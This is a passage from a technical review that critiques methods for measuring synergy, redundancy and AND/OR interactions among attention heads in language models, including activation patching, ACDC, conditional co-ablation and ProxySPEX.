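Head 10.0 lowers the logit difference by 0.235 when it is the only one of the ten heads still working, but raises it by 0.783 in its best context. This makes sense for a name mover, which tends to copy the wrong name without the S-inhibition signal. The standard deviation across the five runs is at most 0.03 for nearly all single-head scores, so noise can't explain a synergy of 1.018.

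Aghilar and colleagues conclude that ordinary activation patching would miss heads such as 10.0 and 9.9, but this is true only of their version, in which the head recomputes its output from inputs that the other ablations have already damaged. Denoising uses the head's clean output and does find head 9.9, whose contribution Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured as 2.58.

The R score also mixes substitution with harm. A perfect substitute can reduce a head's gain no lower than zero. Head 9.6 contributes 0.153 in the empty context, so substitution can account for at most 0.153 of its R of 1.368. The remaining 1.214 or so is harm that the head does in its worst context. In a larger run with 26 heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 have the highest R scores (3.068 and 2.701). Suppression describes those scores better than redundancy does. Reporting U and π directly would make this clear.

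The larger run also shows how much the scores depend on the list of players. The largest gain rises for all ten original heads, and head 9.9's S rises from 0.586 to 2.560. When new contexts are added and the original ones remain available, a head's true largest gain cannot fall and its true smallest gain cannot rise. The smallest gain found for head 9.6 still rises from −1.214 to −1.061, probably because the search covered only some of the 67 million coalitions.

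A test on artificial data with a known structure gives another reason to be careful with R. The estimated scores correlate strongly with the true structure for uniqueness (0.98) and pairwise synergy (0.91), but only weakly for redundancy (0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs). There is therefore better evidence that the method detects synergy than that it detects redundancy.

### Scoring redundancy as substitution

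A negative Shapley interaction score can mean that two features are redundant or that they work against each other. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) instead test directly whether two features can replace each other. They study models that combine two kinds of input, such as a film poster and a plot summary, and train separate modules for unique, synergistic and redundant evidence.

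For features u and v, let g(u), g(v) and g(uv) be the gains from adding one or both of them to a context, and let g_max be the larger of the two single gains. The redundancy score is

base = max(0, min(g(uv), g_max))

span = |g(uv) − g_max|

score = average base / (1 + average span)

The score is meant to be high when the better feature alone does as well as both together. Two-player games show what it detects:

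| Game | g(u), g(v), g(uv) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Suppression | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| SUM | 1, 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| v does nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The score separates redundancy from suppression and XOR, as intended, but it gives a useful feature paired with a useless one the same score as two perfect substitutes, because the formula leaves out the weaker feature's individual gain. Using the smaller of the two individual gains in the base term would fix this. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem in practice by testing only pairs in which both features rank as important.

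The score also depends on the scale of the output. If every gain is 0.1 instead of 1, an OR pair scores 0.100 and an independent pair scores 0.091, so the two are hard to tell apart.

To validate the scores, they masked 5% of the candidate pairs and compared the highest-scoring pairs with randomly chosen ones:

| Accuracy or F1 score after masking | Films | App screens | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
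| Nothing masked | 0.679 | 0.548 | 0.700 |
| Random pairs, synergy module | 0.570 | 0.514 | 0.680 |
| Top synergy pairs | 0.560 | 0.480 | 0.680 |
| Random pairs, redundancy module | 0.614 | 0.524 | 0.684 |
| Top redundancy pairs | 0.593 | 0.517 | 0.675 |

Masking the top redundancy pairs does more damage on all three tasks, but only by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points, with one trained model per task. Masking the top synergy pairs does no extra damage on the hate-speech task. The test also removes both features at once, which shows that a pair matters but not that either feature could replace the other. Masking each feature separately would test that. The scores average over only four random contexts per pair, so they can easily miss a redundancy that appears in few contexts.

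### Reporting more than one score

The conflation argument is a good reason not to rely on a single pair score, but researchers can still use signed indices, for example by reporting several orders. In the three-way XOR, pair dividends of 0 and a triple dividend of 1/2 describe the game completely. U, R and S do not, because each active input has the same scores (0, 0, 1/2) in a two-way XOR. Ten heads have a manageable 175 scores for singles, pairs and triples. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 487,344 triples, so researchers would have to choose which ones to test.

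Another remedy is to report how a pair's derivative varies, for example by giving its average for each context size, which shows both signs in the majority game. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) similarly adds features in random order and plots the contributions of each pair's two features against each other. Redundant pairs form an L shape, because whichever feature is added first gets most of the credit.

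Measuring synergy and redundancy separately helps only if the two measurements aren't then combined into one number. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads by each quantity and then subtracts the ranks. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts a redundancy-based score from a synergy-based one, and Aghilar and colleagues plot S − R for pairs of heads. After the subtraction, a head or pair high in both synergy and redundancy looks the same as one low in both.

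When an experiment covers every coalition of ten heads, each pair has 256 derivatives. A useful summary would give the derivative in the intact model, the average, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. About 13 contexts lie beyond each percentile, so the percentiles are much less sensitive to noise than the minimum and maximum. They still show when a pair is often synergistic and often redundant.

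## Detecting AND and OR dependencies among heads

Measuring every coalition of ten heads takes 1,024 runs per prompt. A circuit search can cover thousands of connections, so researchers can do only a few runs for each one, usually starting from either an intact or a fully corrupted model. The starting point determines whether they find AND gates or OR gates.

### Noising and denoising

If players outside a coalition take their activations from a corrupted prompt, noising head i measures v(N) − v(N∖{i}), its contribution in the largest context, and denoising it measures v({i}) − v(∅), its contribution in the empty context. The noising effect minus the denoising effect therefore equals the sum of the head's Shapley pair scores.

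Noising detects the inputs of an AND gate, because the gate fails when any one of them is missing. It misses the inputs of an OR gate, because the gate needs only one. Denoising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore it.

The formulas above assume that the heads work in parallel. If head A feeds head B, denoising A lets B recompute from a clean input, while v({A}) holds B at its corrupted output. When B only copies what A writes, denoising either head restores the answer and noising either head breaks it. Denoising and noising therefore each detect both heads, even though the chain is an AND game when the two heads are players.

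Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of a real conjunction. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising the head alone fails because the neuron's other input, the embedding of "Peace", is still corrupted. Denoising the neuron works because its clean activation already reflects both words.

### The OR-gate failure in ACDC

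Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about OR gates in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output, replacing the activation on one connection at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

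They built a one-layer transformer in which two heads each output 1 and an MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) from the heads' outputs x and y. ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the MLP is an OR gate that outputs 1 when either or both heads output 1. ACDC deleted the first head it tested because the other head kept the output at 1. It then had to keep the second head, so which head appeared in the circuit depended on the order of testing.

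A method that ranks heads by their gradients found neither head. With both heads on, the ReLU's input is −1, where its slope is zero, so small changes to either head don't affect its output. With both heads off, the input is +1 and the slope is one, so gradients would detect both heads in the corrupted model. Conmy and colleagues thought the problem had many easy fixes and prioritized explaining real language models.

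### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the difference between noising and denoising to label the edges of a circuit. An edge runs from a sender to a receiver. The senders of one receiver form an AND gate if the receiver needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if their contributions add up. A single sender also counts as an ADDER, so a simple chain of heads contains no AND gate under this definition.

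A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is corrupted. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. They derive two corollaries:

- Noising recovers all edges of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates. Denoising recovers all edges of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates.
- The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

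The second corollary holds because an OR gate needs only one working input, while an AND gate needs all of them. A search for a small, faithful circuit can therefore discard an OR gate's backups, which makes the circuit smaller and leaves the gate on.

Chen and colleagues separate the gates by finding one circuit with noising and another with denoising. They label edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER.

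The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits, which the researcher sets. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these edges are labeled AND. Chen and colleagues compared a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges, found acceptable agreement when the sizes were about equal, and then assumed equal sizes throughout. But if the circuits are the same size, each contains the same number of edges that the other lacks, so the number of AND edges must equal the number of OR edges, whatever the model does.

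A second problem is that ACDC and methods that learn which edges to keep still find one edge of each OR gate under noising. Denoising finds that edge too, so the edge is labeled ADDER, and a two-input OR gate appears as one OR edge and one ADDER edge. Only methods that test each edge with all the others unchanged separate the edge types cleanly. One such method is edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates effects from gradients.

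Chen and colleagues also state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of the three gates, but some small games cannot. The table shows the labels these games would get from testing each input separately and ignoring the sign of its effect, as KL divergence does.

| Dependency | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | AND |
| OR | 0 | 1 | OR |
| SUM | 1 | 1 | ADDER |
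| XOR | −1 | 1 | ADDER |
| Suppression, useful head | 0 | 1 | OR |
| Suppression, suppressing head | −1 | 0 | AND |
| Three-head majority | 0 | 0 | None |

XOR has the strongest interaction of any two-head game in the table but gets the label meant for independent contributions. Neither test detects the majority game, because removing one of the three heads or adding one head to none never changes the outcome.

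### Tests of the gate labels in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges of the same type from a receiver in the IOI circuit and measured the change in KL divergence, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little, and removing two ADDER edges did clearly more than removing one. The single-edge results follow largely from the selection rule, since the method labels an edge OR partly because removing it alone does little. The comparison between one and two AND edges is better evidence, because the labels do not guarantee its result.

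To test completeness, they used the IOI task, a task that involves predicting a possible end year for a war, and a grammatical agreement task. They compared noising circuits with circuits based on both noising and denoising, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuit harmed the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts, because EAP finds no OR edges under noising.

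The combined circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds. Among IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, two combined circuits differed from each other by fewer edges than two noising circuits did: about 90 fewer for EdgePruning (a learned-mask method), 22 fewer for ACDC and 5 fewer for EAP. An arbitrary choice among OR edges would produce this pattern. However, EdgePruning's combined circuit comes from averaging two masks, which reduces random variation even without OR gates.

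In the circuits that ACDC found for IOI, AND edges usually came from heads with different roles and OR edges from heads with the same role. For example, induction heads need input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads, while an S-inhibition head can rely on any of several induction heads. ADDER edges often came from MLPs and spanned more layers.

This pattern is plausible, but it comes from one method on one task. Chen and colleagues treat S-inhibition heads as interchangeable inputs to the backup name movers, whereas Aghilar and colleagues found more synergy than redundancy between pairs of S-inhibition heads. Both results could be right, because two heads can be interchangeable for one receiver and both necessary for another.

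The measured proportions of the gate types reflect the discovery method more than the model. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges. EdgePruning also found few AND edges, because it evaluates each edge by its individual effect, and the edges of a gate share that gate's effect.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later applied the gates to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, translating the circuits for two tasks into logical clauses and using a solver to find conflicts between them. Circuits changed substantially during fine-tuning, especially in the attention components, so labels assigned before fine-tuning may not hold afterwards.

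### Conditional co-ablation

Self-repair is the tendency of other components to compensate for an ablated one. Measured by kept performance, it is a negative interaction between the ablated components and those that compensate. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation method searches directly for the compensating heads. The researcher chooses a primary set P, such as the three name movers, and measures every other head u before and after removing P.

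Let z(R) be the vector of logits when the heads in R are ablated. The two effects of u are

e(u) = z(∅) − z({u})

e(u | P) = z(P) − z(P ∪ {u})

The score is the squared size of the second effect minus the squared size of the first, averaged over prompts. The squared size of a logit change is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, so adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change. Scoring all 141 candidate heads requires no gradients and takes 283 evaluations of the prompt set in addition to the intact run.

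Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual heads in the intact model can be insufficient. In their construction, the primary path has state q, which is 1 when the path is present and 0 when it is removed. A backup has activation b, and the output receives

q + (1 − q) · b

This is an OR gate. While q = 1, the backup has no effect on the output and its gradient is zero. A second head with the same activation but no connection to the output also has zero gradient and no ablation effect, so no score based only on each head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish the two. Once q = 0, ablating the backup destroys the answer, while ablating the other head still does nothing.

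A second result connects the method to the OR interactions o(T) defined earlier, here computed separately for each logit:

e(u | P) − e(u) = Σ o(R ∪ {u}), over all nonempty R ⊆ P

This follows from the inversion formula. The joint damage from removing a set is the sum of o(T) over all groups T inside it. Subtracting the damage of P from the damage of P ∪ {u} leaves only the terms for groups that contain u, and subtracting e(u) removes the term for u alone. With three name movers in P, the remaining sum covers three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The experiment measures only this total, in which terms with opposite signs can cancel.

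The score can also have the opposite sign from the interaction, because it compares squared sizes. In experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, backup head 11.2 contributed −0.36 to the logit difference with the name movers present and +0.24 without them. Calculated from these contributions alone, its score would be 0.24² − 0.36² ≈ −0.07, even though the head raises the logit difference only when the name movers are removed.

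### Finding the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the score ranks the eight documented backup name movers above the other heads. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup outranks a randomly chosen head from the rest.

| Score | Ablates the name movers? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score in the intact model | No | 0.665 |
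| Effect after removing the name movers, without subtraction | Yes | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation with pair interactions only | Yes | 0.927 |
| Correlation of output size with the name movers | No | 0.93 |
| The same gradient score, after removal minus before | Yes | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |
| Attention to the correct name | No | 0.96 |
| Change in direct contribution to the logit difference | Yes | 0.971 |

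Subtracting the effect in the intact model raises the AUC from 0.758 to 0.941. Interactions among three or more heads add little, but measuring the pairs separately takes twice as many evaluations.

Two scores that never ablate the name movers do about as well as conditional co-ablation, so finding real backups doesn't always require removing the primary heads. This is consistent with the proof, which doesn't cover attention patterns or correlations between heads. The last score in the table has an advantage because the researchers who first identified the backups used a similar measurement.

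AUC overstates the ranking's precision. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads are documented backup heads, and the top 20 include about six. Some of the other high-scoring heads may be real backups that the original study missed.

The result depends on which heads are removed, since the 16 matched sets described earlier gave an average AUC of only 0.40. Freezing the normalization scales raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the signal.

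Joint ablation confirms that the two groups are redundant:

| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group is close to additive on its own, so the excess comes mainly from redundancy between the two groups. If we treat each group as a single player, their discrete derivative is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72.

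The documented backups account for only part of the self-repair. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to +0.39. Those 133 heads include the negative name movers, so some of the compensation probably comes from heads that stop lowering the logit difference.

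### Completing a circuit

Losing the name movers affects a circuit without the backups differently from the full model. Gong and colleagues measured this incompleteness as the gap between the circuit's drop in logit difference and the full model's. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to the circuit reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads resulted in a gap of 0.50. The circuit with the documented backups had a gap of 0.30.

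However, ranking heads by their effect after removal, without the subtraction, reduced the gap further, to 0.18, even though that ranking is much worse at finding backups. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains the right heads.

A more specific test compared removing the name movers and the eight selected heads with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average when conditional co-ablation selected the heads and 1.24 apart when they were chosen at random. This improvement over random selection is modest for a method with such a high AUC.

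Gong and colleagues also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. On repeated random sequences, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used each score to choose ten more heads to remove. Across all eight models, the total damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when the ten heads were chosen at random.

Random heads are a weak baseline, though. Averaged over model families, the ratio was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation and 6.86 for the best gradient score in the intact model. Many of the relevant heads may already be active in these models, which would leave little dormant behaviour to uncover. The experiment supports using joint ablation in other models, but not the claim that conditional scoring is better there.

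### Where does the primary set come from?

Conditional co-ablation finds backups for a set of heads that the researcher already knows. It still works when that set is incomplete, and removing only one of the three name movers gave an AUC of 0.94. Adding unrelated heads to the full set does more harm, lowering the AUC to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

The two methods could be combined, though neither paper tests this. By the second corollary, a faithful circuit found by noising contains at least one edge from every OR gate. Removing the heads behind those edges and scoring the rest should reveal the missing alternatives. The researcher would have to remove the heads for one role at a time, because ablating the whole circuit would also cut off the signals that the backup heads depend on.

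### Graded gates

A gate label treats each effect as either present or absent, but real effects vary in size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that name mover 9.9 contributed 0.29 to the logit difference in the intact model and 2.58 in the corrupted one. These two numbers describe the head better than a gate label, which would depend on the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, both noising and denoising would detect the head, so it would count as an ADDER. With a threshold of 0.5, only denoising would detect it, so it would count as an OR input.

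Backups also respond gradually. Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measured the extra damage from removing a documented backup:

| Name-mover output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage from removing a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The damage rises by about 0.014 at each step, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on. This linear response fits Ahmad and colleagues' account better than the usual description of a dormant backup that becomes active.

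Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in four larger models that judged statements true or false. They varied the signal in one or two important neurons per model and measured the contribution of smaller downstream units, such as single neurons. Within the normal range of activations, they describe that contribution as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal (+1 for normal and −1 for the opposite answer), "own" is the part that does not depend on it, and γ is a fixed coupling. Of 81 units, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range.

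In this model, the interaction between the signal and a downstream unit is the unit's contribution at λ = 1 minus its contribution at the ablated strength, which equals γ(1 − λ) when λ is the ablated strength. Ablating to the midpoint (λ = 0) gives γ, and swapping fully to the opposite answer (λ = −1) gives 2γ. With a fixed threshold, the same unit could therefore be classified as independent under the midpoint ablation and as an OR input under the full swap.

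## Interactions measured among heads and features

Researchers can check interaction scores on the IOI task against a documented circuit. Most tasks have no such circuit, so interpreting a score depends entirely on how the experiment works. Several studies have measured interactions among heads or internal features on tasks without a documented circuit, and small games show that some of their conclusions don't follow from their measurements.

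### Eight groups of heads in one layer

Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, computed Harsanyi dividends inside single layers of Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads, and each set of four shares its keys and values. They treated each set as one player, which gives eight players and 256 coalitions per layer. (The paper reports eight players for every model, but Qwen2.5-7B has only four key-value heads per layer.)

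To ablate a group, they multiplied its heads' pre-softmax attention scores by 0.00001, so that the heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. They left all other layers intact. The value function was the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), on 300 examples from each dataset.

In every layer, a few coalitions had large positive dividends, most had dividends near zero, and some had clearly negative ones. Qu and colleagues interpret the positive dividends as cooperation and the negative ones as competition.

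Redundancy would produce the same pattern. If two of the eight groups are perfect substitutes, the pair has a dividend of −1, just as it would if one suppressed the other. Qu and colleagues measured all 256 values, so they could distinguish the two cases without running the model again, but their paper reports only the dividends.

A positive dividend doesn't establish cooperation either, because three perfect substitutes have a third-order dividend of +1. The paper's informal definition of a pair's dividend leaves out v(∅), though its formal definition includes it. With one layer's attention flattened and 31 layers still working, v(∅) may be far from zero, so the informal definition would give every pair a spurious interaction.

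### Does recalibration show that heads compete?

Qu and colleagues used the dividends to adjust the model without training. In each layer, they left the coalition with the largest dividend unchanged. In the remaining heads, they cut the attention to any token that received more than 10% on average to a tenth of its value and redistributed the removed attention among the other tokens. They exempted the first token, which models often attend to by default.

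| Llama-3.1-8B accuracy (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (type of question) | 11.60 | 43.80 |
| CB (whether a statement follows from a text) | 64.29 | 82.14 |
| AGNews (news topic) | 73.16 | 88.34 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 68.70 | 76.85 |
| Average of the other four tests | 78.54 | 81.27 |
| Average of all eight | 66.49 | 77.02 |

The first three tests account for 77% of the total gain. On TREC, the original model scored below the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six categories, so the adjustment may mainly have corrected a bias towards certain labels. On six multiple-choice tests, where the model already did well, the average score rose only from 81.78% to 83.53%.

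The gains are useful in practice, but they are weak evidence of competition. Adjusting all heads, with no protected group, made the model worse than before, so it matters that some heads keep their original attention. But without a control that protects a random group of the same size, we can't tell whether the dividends identified the right heads or whether protecting any group would have worked.

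The paper also reports that the sum of all dividends in a layer rose after the adjustment, for example from −3.93 to 371.50 in layer 0, and interprets this as a sign of more cooperation. But the dividends of all nonempty groups add up to v(N) − v(∅) by efficiency, so the sum depends on only two coalitions and would rise even if eight independent groups became more effective. The reported totals are also too large to be average differences in log-odds, so they must have been rescaled or summed over examples.

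### From SPEX to ProxySPEX

Measuring every coalition is feasible with eight players but impossible with 96. *SPEX* avoids measuring them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses a sparse Fourier transform. Each chosen ablation combines many candidate interactions, and the transform then separates them with methods from error-correcting codes. This extends interaction scores from about 20 inputs to about 1,000.

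Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, describe a test on a trolley problem reworded to have a clear right answer, which GPT-4o mini got right only 8% of the time. Single-word scores attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" changed little. SPEX found a strong joint effect of four words: "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley". Replacing all four brought the failure rate close to zero. This is better evidence than a score alone because the researchers replaced the words and observed the effect. Replacing smaller subsets as well would show whether all four words were necessary.

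SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five players among 100. ProxySPEX needs around a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally accurate explanations. It works in four steps:

1. Draw random coalitions, each equally likely, and run the model on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the previous ones.
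3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest.
4. Re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the measured values, if this improves predictions in cross-validation.

The conversion starts at the leaves of a tree and works upwards. At a split on player i, let F₀(T) and F₁(T) be the coefficients from the branches where i is ablated and kept. The combined coefficients are

F(T) = [F₀(T) + F₁(T)] / 2

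F(T ∪ {i}) = [F₀(T) − F₁(T)] / 2

For a two-head AND gate, the tree first splits on head 1. The ablated branch predicts 0, and the kept branch splits on head 2, predicting 1 if head 2 is kept and 0 if it is ablated. This second split has a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for head 2. Combining the two branches gives the correct Fourier coefficients: 1/4 for the constant, −1/4 for each head and +1/4 for the pair.

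A decision tree splits on one player at a time, so it finds an interaction most easily when at least one member of the group also has an effect of its own. In an XOR game between two heads, splitting on either head alone does not improve the fit. Butler and colleagues simulated a game made only of parity terms on groups of five players, and boosted trees did poorly on it. ProxySPEX could therefore miss a set of heads that matter only in combination.

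### 96 heads on a history test

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, with the 96 query heads in each set of layers as the players. They set the outputs of ablated heads to zero and scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate, doubling them if half the heads remained. The value function was accuracy on 120 questions. They measured 5,000 random coalitions for each set of layers, which took about two and a half hours.

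They compared kinds of interaction by their spectral energy, the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients. When all coalitions are weighted equally, this equals a share of variance. Single heads accounted for most of the energy in the early layers. Interactions accounted for a larger share in the later layers, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer.

The concentration within layers is striking because most possible pairs and triples span more than one layer. Three layers of 32 heads contain 1,488 pairs within a layer and 3,072 across layers. If interactions were spread evenly over pairs, about a third of the pair energy would be within layers. For triples, the share would be about a tenth.

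However, the rescaling itself creates some interaction within layers. Suppose a layer has two heads that each add 1 to the output. If one head is ablated, the rescaling doubles the other's contribution, so the output stays at 2. The two heads then look like perfect substitutes even though they are independent. The distortion is much smaller in a layer of 32 heads. If the heads contribute different amounts and everything after them is linear, pair interactions caused by the rescaling have only about 3% of the energy of the single-head effects. Rescaling alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large share of interactions.

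Using accuracy as the metric is a bigger concern because it can make additive contributions look like AND or OR gates. Heads in the last layers write more directly to the answer, so this effect could explain part of the increase with depth. It wouldn't explain why the interactions are mostly within layers, since heads in different late layers add to the same answer. Repeating the analysis with the logit difference would show how much of the trend depends on the metric.

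Energy also has no sign, so the study doesn't establish whether the late heads are synergistic or redundant. Publishing the energy of pairs separately for positive and negative fitted coefficients would help distinguish the two.

### Do the interactions help with pruning?

Butler and colleagues used the fitted functions to choose which heads to keep, then measured accuracy on the remaining 111 questions. They compared ProxySPEX with an additive model fitted by Lasso and with the best of 5,000 randomly chosen sets of heads. ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy at all three pruning levels in all three sets of layers. In some cases, the pruned model was more accurate than the full one.

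This is good evidence that the fitted interactions contain information that single-head scores miss. With 111 questions, though, the standard error of one accuracy score is about four to five percentage points, so small differences could easily be noise. The nine comparisons also use the same questions, so they aren't independent.

Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, found a similar limit to single-head scores in video transformers with 384 heads. In each of 3,000 trials, they ablated a random quarter of the heads by replacing each head's output with its mean. They then ranked every head by the average loss of accuracy when it was in the ablated set. Ablating a set of "local" heads, which attend mostly to nearby parts of a video, did more damage than ablating the same number of top-ranked heads.

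Unless it comes from sampling error, that result implies interactions, because in an additive game no set can do more damage than an equally large set of top-ranked players. Either the local heads can partly replace one another, so their individual scores understate their importance, or the top-ranked heads depend on one another, so their joint damage is less than the sum of their individual scores. An interaction index for each set would distinguish the two explanations, but Yang and colleagues did not compute one.

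### ProxySHAP and the residual correction

ProxySPEX calculates the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from those of the network. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in 2026, improves the calculation and offers an optional correction.

The method extracts interaction indices directly from the leaves of the trees. Each leaf requires some players to be kept and others to be ablated. For example, a leaf that predicts c when head 1 is kept and head 2 is ablated contributes a dividend of c to head 1 and −c to the pair. Adding up these contributions gives any index that is a weighted sum of dividends. The Fourier route can produce up to 4ᵈ coefficients for a tree of depth d, so it must discard many when trees are deep.

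Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ. None of these tests used attention heads as players. In many of the tabular tests, the model being explained was made of decision trees, which favours a tree-based method like ProxySHAP, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors on neural networks.

The correction reuses the same model runs to estimate the interactions in the residual, which is v minus the trees' prediction, and adds them to the trees' interactions. The correction removes the trees' bias but adds noise, which grows with the number of players and the size of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of runs is far greater than nᵏ⁻¹ for groups of up to k players. In their medium-sized games, meeting the second condition took more than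 10,000 runs.

For pairs among 96 heads, nᵏ⁻¹ is 96. The history study used 5,000 runs, which is about 52 times that but less than 10,000. The correction is worth trying for pairs, with a check on whether it improves predictions on new coalitions. For triples, nᵏ⁻¹ is 9,216, so 5,000 runs are too few.

### Dividends of joint entropy

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) defines a game whose players are the heads in one layer, and it uses no ablation. The study records which tokens each head attends to most on 500 mathematics problems. A coalition's value is based on the joint entropy H of its members' records, which measures how unpredictable the records are together.

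The signs need care. If v is the joint entropy, the dividend of a pair is

H(1,2) − H(1) − H(2) = −I(1;2)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one head's record reveals about the other's. Mutual information can't be negative, so the dividend can't be positive. The dividend of a triple is the co-information, which is I(1;2) minus the mutual information of heads 1 and 2 once we know head 3. It is positive when three heads copy one another and negative when one head's record is the XOR of two independent ones.

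| | v = H | v = −H |
|---|---|---|
| Pair dividend | Minus mutual information | Mutual information |
| Triple dividend | Co-information | Minus co-information |
| Triple, three identical heads | Positive | Negative |
| Triple, one head the XOR of the others | Negative | Positive |

The paper's main text sets the value to H, but its formula for pairs gives +I, which matches −H. The appendix derivation also arrives at −H, then drops the minus sign. The reported dividends are all positive for pairs and all negative for triples, and Bouchaffra concludes that the triples are redundant. That conclusion is correct if the value is −H, but under the main text's definition the triples would be synergistic.

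A more serious problem is that 500 examples are too few. Nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer have a dividend of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. The calculation gives this value if every head has a different record for every problem. Each head's estimated entropy is then ln 500, and so is the joint entropy of any group, so the estimated mutual information of every pair is ln 500 + ln 500 − ln 500 = ln 500. Even two unrelated heads would get this score, because a unique record identifies the problem and therefore the other head's record.

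The GPT-2 results also fit this explanation. Head 1 in the first layer has a lower entropy than the others, and the pair dividends range from about 5.4 to 6.2. If head 1 has an entropy of 5.403 and every other single or joint entropy is ln 500, the dividend of heads 0, 1 and 2 should be −5.403, which is the value the paper reports. The negative triples are therefore not evidence of redundancy among the heads. A useful test would be to check whether the scores change after shuffling one head's records across the problems, which destroys any real relationship.

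Bouchaffra also prunes GPT-2 by scoring each head as its entropy plus half the sum of its mutual information with the other heads. The entropy term has the sign it would have if sets of heads were valued by their joint entropy H, but the mutual information term has the sign it would have under −H. In a 12-head layer where every single and joint entropy is ln 500, or about 6.215, each head would score 40.4, but its Shapley value in the joint-entropy game would be 6.215/12, or 0.52.

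Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing random heads raised it to about 38.0. When the other entropies are at their maximum, the score ranks heads only by their own entropy. This result therefore suggests that heads with more repetitive attention are safer to remove, but it provides little evidence about interactions.

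### Feature triplets in a model of single cells

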